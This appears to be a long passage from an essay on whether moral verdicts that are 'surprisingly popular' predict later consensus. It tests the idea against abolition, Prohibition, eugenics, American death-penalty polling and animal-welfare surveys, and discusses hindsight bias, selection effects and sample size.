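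Even a perfect measure of this kind would weight people by how much they published, and leave out readers who never published. Someone who writes that slavery is not cruel puts "slavery" next to "cruel", just as an abolitionist does. Eighteenth-century pamphleteers also used "slavery" for taxes and tyranny they disliked, so a slaveholder could denounce it without meaning the ownership of slaves. The lists of virtue and vice words are modern, which introduces some bias into the scores for 1800. Most importantly for the gap, the method gives only one score per decade, so it can't separate what writers thought from what they believed other people thought.

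In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) developed a method for finding which texts lie behind a moral shift. It groups documents by topic and checks whether leaving out a topic returns the moral score to its earlier level. They tried it on tweets and recent news, not on slavery. Applied to the 1860s, it might show how much of the drop came from war reporting, but it would not produce a meta-prediction.

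### Whose verdicts count

Enslaved people are almost absent from all this material. They did not vote in Parliament or in the Yearly Meeting, and the Germantown protest reports their wishes only at second hand, repeating hearsay that most had come "against their will or consent".

Including them could change the result completely. In Henry's day about two in five people in Virginia lived in slavery. Suppose that 30% of the free population condemned slavery and that free people expected 20% of one another to do so. Among the free, condemnation was then surprisingly popular by 10 points, though a minority view. Now suppose that 95% of enslaved people condemned it:

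share of all Virginians who condemned slavery = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 95 = 56%

Condemnation becomes the majority verdict, so majority rule selects it without any meta-predictions. On these numbers, the apparent foresight of a few free dissenters would result from leaving 40% of the population out of the poll.

The 95% figure is a guess, though a reasonable one. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people fought for their freedom and won it by 1804, and the Germantown petitioners had thought that slaves in Pennsylvania might revolt too. A person can hate her own enslavement without believing that slavery is always wrong, so resistance is not quite a verdict in the required sense. But a revolt seems at least as good evidence of a moral opinion as Henry's letter.

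A researcher who adds enslaved people's verdicts must also add their predictions. Subtracting the free population's prediction of 20% from the new total of 56% would give a gap of +36 points, but that would compare the verdicts of both groups with a prediction free people made only about one another. Enslaved people might have predicted others' views very accurately, since their safety could depend on reading their owners correctly, or quite inaccurately, since few owners would have confided their doubts to them. It is hard even to guess which from the surviving documents.

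### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Whoever makes these coding decisions knows that abolition won. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about how the event ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of those four were misinformed. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

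In one sample, people who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it in every comparison, and this increase was the largest. Two further experiments, with 80 and 94 students, tested whether people could ignore what they had been told about the outcome.

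| Task for those told an outcome | Comparisons in which the estimate rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how likely it was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they did not know it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what uninformed students had answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The last task is most like a historical coder's, because it involves judging what people believed when they did not know the outcome. The students who tried it did only slightly better than those who were free to use their knowledge of the outcome.

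Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, people told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78, compared with 4.11 among people told of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, the Germantown protest looks like an important clue to Quaker opinion because Quakers later turned against slavery. If they had not, a historian might have passed over it as the complaint of four immigrants.

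Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings. It seems safe to expect some bias in a person coding old documents, but not to correct for it by subtracting ten points.

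### What hindsight does to the gap

Nobody can predict which way the gap would move. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes between misremembering one's own earlier judgment, seeing an outcome as inevitable, and seeing it as foreseeable. A coder has no judgment from 1790 to misremember, but she may be prone to the other two.

Suppose 20% of a population condemned slavery and people predicted that 15% did, a gap of +5 percentage points. A coder who thinks abolition was inevitable may read ambiguous letters as condemnation and record 30%, which raises the gap to +15. If she thinks everyone could foresee abolition, she may instead record the prediction as 25%, which changes the gap to −5.

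People have another bias about past opinions. In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) asked Americans how public opinion had shifted on 51 questions. Mastroianni describes the studies in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. In the first, 943 people each saw 20 of the questions and estimated the answers in the earliest and latest polls. The average estimate of change was wrong on 98% of the questions. People exaggerated the change on 57%, underestimated it on 20%, and got its direction wrong on another 20%. Older people, who had lived through more of the change, did no better.

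A second study traced much of the error to a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. A coder who shares this stereotype might estimate that 10% of people condemned slavery in 1790 when 20% did. The coder who finds abolition inevitable errs in the opposite direction, and the two errors won't neatly cancel.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the data together with two other surveys, covering 2,236 people in total, and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.72 between perceived and actual change. Among participants who thought an opinion had changed, 70% got the direction right. Both findings can be true, because people may know which opinions moved most and still be far off about the percentages. The gap, however, depends on the percentages. A coder can be right that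 condemnation of slavery grew and still misjudge its level in 1790 by 20 points, which is more than most gaps one would hope to detect.

Laws can mislead a coder in a similar way. Mastroianni recounts a study in which Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck questioned Americans before and after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. People's own support did not change, but they believed that other people's had risen. A coder could likewise take the legality of slavery in 1790 as evidence that most Britons approved of it, or Parliament's vote to abolish it in 1833 as evidence that most had turned against it.

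### Remedies for hindsight

Hindsight affects both the choice of case and the wording of the question. Abolition became the standard example because it succeeded, so a test should also include causes that gained support and then lost it. "Was slavery wrong?" is a modern question. People in 1792 more often asked whether Parliament should end the slave trade, how fast, and at whose expense. Researchers should use the question that the documents answer, even if it makes the test less interesting.

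Coders should not know which practice a passage is about. Henry's sentence about what "every thinking honest man" rejects never names slavery, so a researcher could mix it with similar remarks about drink, duelling or usury and ask coders what share of people each writer had in mind. The Germantown protest can't be disguised this way, because it refers to stolen men and to wives separated from their husbands. Coders should guess the practice after each passage, so that the researcher can see how often the blinding failed.

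The researcher can set the coding rules before reading the documents, so that no one can bend them to suit the result. The rules would state what "few", "most" and "forbear" stand for, which population each remark describes, and whether words or conduct count as the verdict. Two coders can then apply the rules separately, and Cohen's kappa will measure how far they agree. But whoever writes the rules still knows how abolition ended, so it would be wise to develop them on another moral cause first.

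Warning coders about hindsight probably achieves nothing. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for reconstruction. Participants in one experiment first judged with hindsight how likely an outcome had been, giving an average of 58.85%. When asked to judge it again as if they did not know the outcome, they lowered the average to 49.22%. A coder who reads the newspapers of 1791, including the defences of the trade, before any abolitionist letters may manage a similar adjustment.

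Answers recorded before the outcome are better than any of these corrections. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave. The researchers could detect the error only because they had kept the original answers. For abolition, the archives hold the signatures and the parliamentary votes but almost no estimates of other people's opinions. A language model trained only on text from before 1792 might supply such estimates, if it can stand in for the people who wrote that text.

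### Whether abolition could have failed

Suppose a researcher overcame all these difficulties and found that condemnation of the slave trade was surprisingly popular in 1792. The gap rule's prediction would then be correct. The value of that success as evidence would depend partly on how likely abolition was at the time, and historians disagree about that.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams explained abolition as a result of economic change, connecting it with the declining importance of Britain's Caribbean colonies. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament ended it, so Britain acted against its economic interest. Drescher gives much more weight to popular mobilisation. His account fits the gap rule better because it makes public opinion a cause of abolition, though that does not mean abolition was certain.

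In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that people had felt uneasy about slavery long before anyone organised against it, and that unease alone changed very little. In his account, organised opposition grew out of the American Revolution, when Britons and colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and opposing slavery became a way to claim moral standing. Without that quarrel, the campaign of 1787 might not have formed. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery could have survived into a modern industrial world.

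The campaign's history gives this view some support. The Commons rejected abolition by almost two to one in 1791, and the trade continued for another 15 years after the 1792 vote. Mass support could even harm the campaign. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes that it sometimes scared the government, at a time when working people in the manufacturing towns were beginning to organise politically.

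Someone who thinks abolition was likely can answer that it was only delayed. Slavery also became illegal in one country after another during the nineteenth century, through revolution in Saint-Domingue, civil war in the United States and legislation in Brazil. This pattern suggests a strong underlying tendency, but the cases were not independent, because Britain spent decades pressing other governments to end the slave trade. If the British campaign had collapsed in 1792, some of the later campaigns might never have begun.

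One can learn something from the fact that abolition happened, though not much. Fischhoff and Beyth give an example in which raising an estimate after the event is perfectly proper. Someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, replacing each ball, and gets two of each colour. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise above 50%. When every mixture is equally likely at the start, the estimate after s successes in n draws is:

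estimated chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The fifth ball raises the chance of blue from 3/6 to 4/7, or 57%. British abolition happened only once, so it is like a single draw. Someone who began with no idea how likely abolition was would raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 after learning that it happened, which is still far from certainty.

Even this is too generous if Brown and MacAskill are right, because there is separate evidence that abolition could easily have failed. If its chance of success was about 50% in 1792, then any gap that year between what people thought of the slave trade and what they thought their neighbours thought would have preceded success in half of the possible histories and failure in the other half. A rule that predicted abolition would have been right by luck. Only more cases can separate skill from this kind of luck, and even then a rule with no skill would get at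 least 14 out of 20 evenly balanced cases right about 6% of the time.

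## Moral causes that rose and fell: Prohibition, eugenics and the death penalty

On segregation, same-sex marriage and abolition, the side that gained ground is the side most people in the same country take today. A rule tested only on such cases never gets the chance to predict a victory that failed to come or didn't last. Prohibition, eugenics and the American death penalty provide that chance, because each won wide support and then lost much of it. (Whether a cause that loses support was mistaken is a separate question.)

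### Prohibition

In January 1919 the American states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink from January 1920. They repealed it with the Twenty-first Amendment in December 1933. *Group Process and Communication Patterns in Collective Behavior* traces the Prohibition movement to rural America and links it with agrarian populism, religious fundamentalism and women's suffrage, a mixture that fits neither side of present-day politics.

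If the Prohibition amendments reflected public opinion, someone who predicted in 1900 that the "dry" verdict would win was right in 1919 and wrong in 1933. But the amendments are a rough guide to that opinion. In *Psychology in Relation to Social and Political Problems*, the social psychologist Floyd Allport and two students, Dickens and Shanck, thought that many of the representatives who passed the Eighteenth Amendment saw themselves partly as experts chosen to "run the government". Local ballots are closer to a count of verdicts. *Topical Summaries of Current Literature* mentions a study of more than 14,000 local votes on liquor in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Michigan, but ballots don't record how voters expect others to vote.

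The best-known polls of the early 1930s came from the *Literary Digest*, a magazine that mailed millions of ballots. In 1930 about 40% of respondents wanted repeal, 29% wanted a weaker law and 30% wanted strict enforcement. An analyst could report that 70% wanted change or that 60% did not want full repeal. In 1932, when the magazine offered only two options, almost three-quarters chose repeal. Respondents were not a random sample, and the same method badly mispredicted the 1936 presidential election. But the state votes on repeal in 1933 also came out nearly three to one in favor.

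None of these polls measured what people thought others wanted. The nearest evidence is Richard Schanck's 1932 study of a village of three or four hundred people. He asked 52 Methodists which answers were proper for them as members of their church, and then what they privately felt. Answering as church members, the overwhelming majority would play games such as rook and flinch but not games with ordinary playing cards, while the most common private view was that any card game was fine without gambling. On baptism, over 90% insisted on sprinkling when answering as church members and 8% accepted either sprinkling or immersion, but 70% privately accepted either.

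These answers imply a positive gap for the more permissive verdicts, but its size depends on what the villagers believed about one another. If every Methodist assumed that the others' church answers were their private opinions, the gap for accepting either form of baptism was 70 − 8 = +62 points. If they expected 39% to privately accept either form, halfway between the two figures, the gap was +31 points. If they all knew the true figure, there was no gap. Schanck had asked what was proper, and people can know that their neighbours privately break a rule.

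There is some reason to think the villagers were mistaken. At the village's bridge parties, a few Methodists and Baptists sat in the corner playing rook or flinch, so their public behaviour did not reveal their private views. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* reports that Schanck attributed much of the villagers' misjudgment to one particularly vocal and devout resident.

The published figures are about cards and baptism, so they apply to Prohibition only by analogy. Allport suggested measuring drinking in a similar way. He thought an honest opponent of the law should admit that he didn't want to obey it and that "there is probably an undetermined number of people like me". If Americans in the 1920s underestimated that number, the verdict that alcohol should be legal was surprisingly popular, and the gap rule would have correctly predicted repeal.

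However, a person who drinks in private may still support a ban. According to Time's *Prohibition Silk Hat*, the biologist Raymond Pearl concluded that Americans wanted "both things at once, a Prohibition law and liquor". Researchers at the time knew that drinking and support for the law were separate matters. In *Experimental Comparison of a Statistical and a Case History Technique*, each of 238 University of Chicago students wrote about a thousand words on their experiences and feelings about both Prohibition laws and drinking. To identify surprisingly popular verdicts, a survey in the 1920s would have had to ask people for their own verdict on the law and a prediction of other people's verdicts.

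### Eugenics

Supporters of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, presented it as a moral advance. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, said in 1904 that it must enter the national conscience "like a new religion". Many supporters argued that preventing hereditary illness was kinder than leaving future children to suffer from it. Supporters included socialists, feminists and conservatives. By the late 1920s, hundreds of American colleges taught eugenics.

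Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". About thirty states eventually had such laws, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under them. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of respondents approved of sterilising "mental defectives". Opinion later turned against the practice, though no good series of polls shows exactly when. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, and its governor apologised in 2002.

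Galton spoke as though most people did not yet share his view, so his verdict was probably a dissenting one. It would have looked prophetic in 1937 but would count as a false alarm today, at least if the question is whether the state may sterilise people without their consent. The result would be less certain if the question were about "eugenics" in general, because people still disagree about screening embryos for disease.

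The history of eugenics also challenges the idea that dissenters know something others don't. Supporters were often well educated and claimed expert knowledge of heredity. A researcher in 1910 might well have found that better-informed people favoured sterilisation. Yet much of the science was wrong, including the claim that a single gene caused "feeble-mindedness". Some of the most determined opponents were religious. G. K. Chesterton, who later became a Catholic, published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. Schooling is therefore a poor guide to whether people know the relevant facts, particularly when the experts are mistaken.

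### The death penalty since 1936

Opinion on the death penalty has changed direction more than once in ninety years of polling. The figures up to 2025 are from Gallup, which asks whether people favour the death penalty for a person convicted of murder. Angelus News' *Poll* reports Gallup's result for October 2026.

| Date | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1936 | 59% | 38% |
| November 1953 | 68% | 25% |
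| March 1960 | 53% | 36% |
| January 1965 | 45% | 43% |
| May 1966 | 42% | 47% |
| June 1967 | 54% | 38% |
| April 1976 | 66% | 26% |
| September 1994 | 80% | 16% |
| October 2001 | 68% | 26% |
| October 2016 | 60% | 37% |
| October 2025 | 52% | 44% |
| October 2026 | 49% | 45% |

May 1966 was the only time in the series when opponents of the death penalty outnumbered supporters. A forecast made then using the majority rule (strictly, the larger side) would have selected opposition, and so would one based on the past trend. Extending the change since 1953 on the logit scale gives about 6% in favour by September 1994, but the actual figure was 80%.

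The gap rule would probably have failed as well. No figures for perceived opinion in 1966 are at hand, but if people's beliefs about public opinion were six years out of date, they would have put opposition at 36%, its 1960 level, and the gap for opposition would have been 47 − 36 = +11 points. None of these methods could have anticipated events such as the rise in crime. The murder rate roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and 1980.

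The later consensus depends on the date chosen for scoring. By any ordinary threshold, there was a consensus for the death penalty in 1994, but in October 2026 there is no consensus on either side. 24hod.sk's *Podpora trestu smrti klesla v USA na 55-ročné minimum, ukázal nový prieskum* (2026) reports a poll of 1,200 adults with a margin of error of 4 points, which is too wide to establish which side is larger. A 1966 forecast that opponents would prevail was therefore badly wrong after 28 years and is still undecided after 60.

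The start date also matters. Supporters were ahead in January 1965 and June 1967, so the majority rule would have predicted the opposite outcome from either date. The 1966 figure is the lowest in the series, and support was likely to rise from there if only because part of that low figure was chance.

Even with both dates fixed, the result depends on the pollster. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) put support at 66%, enough for a consensus at a 60% threshold. Pew surveys people online, while Gallup has traditionally telephoned them, and this can affect the result. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* reported 65% in favour online and 55% by telephone in September 2019. News may also have contributed to the difference between Pew and Gallup, because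 Gallup's interviews began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee.

Question wording can reverse the majority. In October 2019, 56% of Gallup's respondents favoured the death penalty. When Gallup asked that month whether death or life imprisonment was the better penalty for murder, 60% chose life imprisonment and 36% chose death. Both questions are about policy, and Gallup did not start asking whether the death penalty is morally acceptable until 2001. In May 2026, 52% said it was and 39% said it was wrong.

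A researcher can limit this freedom by naming the question and the pollster in advance, scoring every forecast after the same intervals (say 10, 20 and 30 years), and averaging several polls around each date. For example, Gallup's five October polls from 2022 to 2026 average 52.4% in favour, but the latest poll alone doesn't show a majority.

### A measured gap that pointed the wrong way

The death penalty also provides something rare, a survey question about other people's views. In an overview from 2002, Gallup reported that 60% of Americans thought most people favoured the death penalty for murder and 28% thought most opposed it. Actual opinion was 68% to 26%. With the 75-and-25 conversion used for same-sex marriage, and leaving out everyone else:

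average prediction = (60 × 75 + 28 × 25) / 88 = 59.1%

gap for support = 68 − 59.1 = +8.9 points

The gap is zero or positive for almost any pair of values equally far from 50%, so support was probably surprisingly popular, and the gap rule would have selected it, as the majority rule did. Over the next 25 years, support fell by 19 points and lost its majority. Supporters still slightly outnumbered opponents in October 2026, so a lenient scorer could count the forecast as correct, but anyone who took the gap as a sign that support would grow would have been wrong.

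Perception lag doesn't explain this gap. Support had already fallen from 80% in 1994, so people with out-of-date beliefs should have overestimated it, but the public appears to have underestimated it. People may have guessed towards the middle. Gallup considered the public's estimates remarkably accurate, but thought this was largely because most people assumed others agreed with them. Among supporters, 67% believed most Americans were in favour, compared with about half of opponents.

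Gallup asked for the same kind of estimate about the choice between the death penalty and life imprisonment. In that poll, 44% thought most people preferred the death penalty and 42% thought most preferred life imprisonment, while actual preferences were 52% and 43%. The same conversion gives a gap of +1.4 points for the death penalty, too small to mean much. By 2019 more people preferred life imprisonment, but the gap had not clearly pointed in either direction.

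The past trend predicted the direction better, because support was already falling, but it predicted the level no better. A straight line through the 1994 and 2001 figures gives about 26% for 2026, which is 23 points too low, while a forecast of no change is 19 points too high. The age difference did not predict the decline either. In October 2001 adults under 30 were as supportive as older people, yet Gallup attributes much of the later decline to younger generations. Some members of those generations were children in 2001 or not yet born, so no survey of adults that year could have recorded their verdicts.

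Opinion on the death penalty also did not simply follow beliefs about its effects. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought it deterred murder and 72% favoured it. By October 2011, only 32% thought it was a deterrent, but 61% still favoured it. Most supporters had other reasons. In 2001, almost half said that the punishment fits the crime, while 10% mentioned deterrence.

### Why the list can't start with the winners

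A researcher who collects causes that ended in today's consensus, and then checks whether each was once surprisingly popular, will never find a false alarm. An invented set of 200 minority verdicts from the same year shows how much this hides:

| | Became the later consensus | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Not surprisingly popular | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

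The researcher looks back at the 40 successes, finds that 30 had a positive gap, and concludes that the rule works 75% of the time. But someone using the rule in advance would have predicted success for 120 verdicts and been right about only 30, or 25%. The gap still carries some information, since the success rate was 20% among all the verdicts and 12.5% among those without a positive gap.

Collecting only famous reversals would bias the result the other way. Prohibition and eugenics are in this section because they lost support, so they can show that false alarms are possible but not how common they are.

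A better rule would include every moral question in a large archive that asked the same respondents for both their own verdict and their estimate of other people's. For American opinion, a researcher could search the Roper Center's polls for all such questions asked before 1996, which leaves thirty years for scoring. Two people who see only the wording would decide which questions are moral. The rule would include the 1968 segregation question, which has both parts, as well as qualifying questions on which opinion did not change. Gallup's death-penalty question from around 2002 would be too recent to include for a few more years.

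The archive is also biased, because pollsters tend to ask what other people think when an issue is in the news and often drop a question once the answers stop changing. Many old questions will therefore have no later poll results. The researcher can partly fix this by asking them again today in their original wording, and should report how many still can't be scored.

### How many questions are enough

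Suppose that this search yields 20 questions, all independent, and that the rule is compared with a coin flip. The chance that a coin gets at least 15 right is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 hits, divided by the number of possible results:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.0207

Doubling this, to allow for a rule that does worse than chance, gives a two-sided p of 0.041. With 14 hits it is 0.115, so the rule needs at least 15 hits out of 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a rule that is right 70% of the time would reach 15 in only about 42% of such tests. The researcher would need about 50 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rule.

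Beating a coin flip is also a weak test. Only the questions on which the gap rule and the majority rule disagree can show that the gap rule is better. If they disagree on five, the gap rule can't reach statistical significance even if it is right on all five (p = 0.0625). If they disagree on six, it must be right on all six (p = 0.031).

Each question counts as a separate test in these figures, but opinions on many moral questions shift together. *Support for the death penalty is the lowest since the early 70s* (Death Penalty Focus) reports that Gallup linked the fall in support for executions with growing acceptance of same-sex marriage, legal marijuana and having children outside marriage. These shifts can also stall together. *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) quotes Gallup's Megan Brenan as saying that the trend towards permissive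 attitudes "has largely plateaued or pulled back in recent years". A different scoring date could therefore change the result for many questions at once.

A rule that scores 16 out of 20 by always betting on the liberal side has an apparent p of 0.012, but it may have made one lucky guess about the direction of a single broad change. A common formula estimates how many independent questions a correlated set is worth:

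effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between hits on two different questions. The values of ρ below are illustrative.

| Correlation between hits | What 20 questions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

With three independent questions, even a perfect score gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Adding similar questions hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.3 between questions, the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

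It helps to use questions from different periods and countries because changes in opinion on them are less likely to share one cause. Periods when opinion moved in a conservative direction, as it did on the death penalty between 1966 and 1994, are especially useful because a rule that always predicts liberal change fails there. If hits are correlated at 0.3 within a wave of change but not between waves, 33 questions spread evenly over 11 unrelated waves provide about as much information as 20 independent questions. Finding 11 unrelated waves, each with surveys that asked people what others thought, would be much harder than finding 33 questions.

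## Animal welfare, where no later consensus exists yet

Nobody knows whether most people in 2047 will condemn factory farming, accept it, or have lost interest because something cheaper has replaced meat. Researchers therefore can't yet use animal welfare to test whether the gap rule works. But they can collect the verdicts and meta-predictions that nobody collected about slavery, and record a forecast now, while hindsight can't influence it.

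### Support for a ban

In October 2017 the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,094 American adults about food and farming. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reports that, among those with an opinion, 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, which the survey described as large-scale, mostly indoor farming that aims for maximum production at minimal cost. In the same group, 47.4% supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming. When people without an opinion are included, support falls to 42%, 43% and 30% respectively, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*.

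Norwood and Murray (2018), in *Food Demand Survey*, wrote that the slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous" in a country where more than 90% of people regularly eat meat. They repeated the questions in their monthly survey at Oklahoma State University and found 47% support. When they asked the supporters whether they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses, 27.1% said no. Counting those people as opponents leaves about 34% in favour. Norwood and Murray thought even this was too high, because earlier questions, such as one about discomfort with how the food industry uses animals, may have influenced the answers.

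Rethink Priorities, a think tank, doubted that the follow-up question had caught everyone who misunderstood, since people may be embarrassed to admit misunderstanding. In 2022 it tested support for a slaughterhouse ban again, this time giving respondents a definition and an argument on each side. In a survey of 700 people, support was 20.4% among those who only answered and 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer, though both estimates were imprecise. A survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answer, found 15.7% support. These lower figures also depend on the wording. The argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, and someone who objects only to how farms treat animals might reject it.

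Other polls cover factory farming or particular practices. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports that 56% of British and 45% of American respondents supported a ban on factory farming, but only 1% named the subject among their country's three most important issues. In a Faunalytics poll of 1,049 Americans, between 71% and 85% disapproved of various common farming practices, according to Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*. Humane World for Animals' *Animal welfare barometer 2026 Germany* (2026) found that 79.2% of Germans wanted their government to support an EU-wide ban on the fur industry. Faunalytics and Humane World for Animals both work on behalf of animals, which is a reason to check the wording of their questions.

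### Votes and purchases

A vote has consequences that a survey answer lacks. The table shows six public votes on the treatment of animals.

| Place and year | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | More space for hens, pigs and calves, including those whose products come from other states | about 78% |
| California, 2018 | A similar law with detailed space requirements | about 63% |
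| Switzerland, 2022 | Organic welfare standards for all farm animals within 25 years | about 37% |
| Sioux Falls, 2022 | No new slaughterhouses in the city | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | No slaughterhouses in the city | about 36% |
| Colorado, 2024 | No hunting of mountain lions, bobcats or lynx | about 45% |

The two successful proposals regulated how farmers keep animals and left every kind of meat on sale. The Swiss proposal would have changed a whole industry, and the Denver proposal would have closed a lamb slaughterhouse and put its workers out of work. The Sioux Falls vote is weak evidence about animal welfare, because the group behind the ban objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby and said it supported slaughterhouses outside the city. Faunalytics' *Different Strokes For Different Folks* reports that over 60% of Americans said they would vote for a measure to help farmed animals. That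 is consistent with the results in Massachusetts and California, but it would poorly predict the other four results.

People's purchases differ even more from what they tell pollsters. About 5.5% of Norwood and Murray's respondents were vegetarian or vegan, so even if all of them wanted to ban slaughterhouses, more than 40% of the sample ate meat and wanted a ban. Rethink Priorities notes that economists have found a similar "vote-buy gap" for eggs, with many people voting to ban a product they buy.

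Someone who wants a cage-free law but buys the cheaper eggs need not be a hypocrite, because a law applies to everyone, while one shopper who pays more changes almost nothing on farms. But someone could reply that people say they care only until they see the price, and that their purchases show how much they really care. A researcher has to decide in advance whether a survey answer, a vote or a purchase counts as the verdict, and ask people to predict the same thing.

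### A gap of 24 points

One American survey did ask people what they thought others wanted. Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States* describes how researchers questioned 2,074 people online in August 2024. A federal law against cruelty to wild animals had the support of 86%, but respondents estimated that 62% of the public would support it:

gap for the law = 86 − 62 = +24 points

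*Nationwide Survey Reveals Strong Public Support for Greater Wildlife Protection* (Project Coyote, 2024) reports that public support exceeded people's estimates of it by roughly 20 to 30 points on every animal issue examined. Project Coyote, a campaign group, helped produce the survey. The Animal-Human Policy Center at Colorado State University led the research and has since published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

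The cruelty law can't be used to distinguish the gap rule from the majority rule, because most respondents supported it and also expected most other people to. A federal ban on octopus farming had 67% support. If its gap was also between 20 and 30 points, people expected only 37% to 47% support and mistook a majority view for a minority one, but both rules would still select the ban.

A ban on factory farming would be a better test, because in 2017 its supporters were just short of a majority. No published survey appears to have asked Americans to predict one another's answers to that question. The nearest substitute is the predictions that the Sentience Institute's researchers made before their survey. For each of 17 questions, they gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Four results fell outside their ranges, about as many as expected, but all four were higher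 than predicted. They included support for banning slaughterhouses (predicted 15–42%) and animal farming (4–30%). Anthis guessed that other people would have expected even less support, but the test requires predictions from the respondents themselves.

Pluralistic ignorance could explain the gap in the 2024 survey. Vinding argues in *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge* that most people care about animals but don't realise how many others do, and that people's private ideals are more compassionate than their actions suggest. Shoppers can see other people buying meat, but not their misgivings about it. Perception lag is a less likely cause, at least for slaughterhouses, because support for banning them has shown no clear trend. It was 47.4% in 2017, and two later surveys by the Sentience Institute found 44.8% and 49.1%.

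Social Change Lab found that people who knew more about factory farming were more opposed to it, which hints that opposition may reflect knowledge most people lack. However, opposing it may lead people to read about it, and only 14.5% of respondents in the 2024 survey felt very or extremely knowledgeable about which animals suffer most. A better test would be whether the well informed also predict other people's answers more accurately, as Prelec's hierarchy of knowledge requires.

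### Looking better than other people

A simpler explanation is that people like to appear caring, to themselves as well as to pollsters. Suppose half of a country privately supports a stricter animal welfare law, and one in five opponents claims to support it. The poll records 60% support. If people also underestimate how much others care and predict 45%, the gap is +15 points, even though nobody has special knowledge about animals or the future.

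Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay studied this kind of self-flattery in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017). They asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence, and to say how desirable each trait was. Some difference between the two ratings can be reasonable, because people know more about themselves than about strangers. After allowing for this, Tappin and McKay found that virtually everyone still overrated their own moral qualities, and by more than they overrated their other qualities. The study covered only character traits, so it doesn't show how much the same habit distorts estimates of other people's political opinions.

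The 2017 survey shows a similar pattern. While 58.0% agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, 75.4% said that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals. Some respondents may well have bought from better farms, but it is unlikely that so many did.

The votes give a rough idea of how much polls might exaggerate support. In the 2024 survey, 90% supported state laws giving pigs enough room to stand up and turn around. When Massachusetts and California voted on broader laws that included this requirement, support was 12 and 27 points lower. The comparison is loose because the places, dates and proposals differ. But if answers about the cruelty law were inflated by similar amounts, and respondents' estimate of 62% referred to how people would really vote, the gap of +24 would shrink to between +12 and −3.

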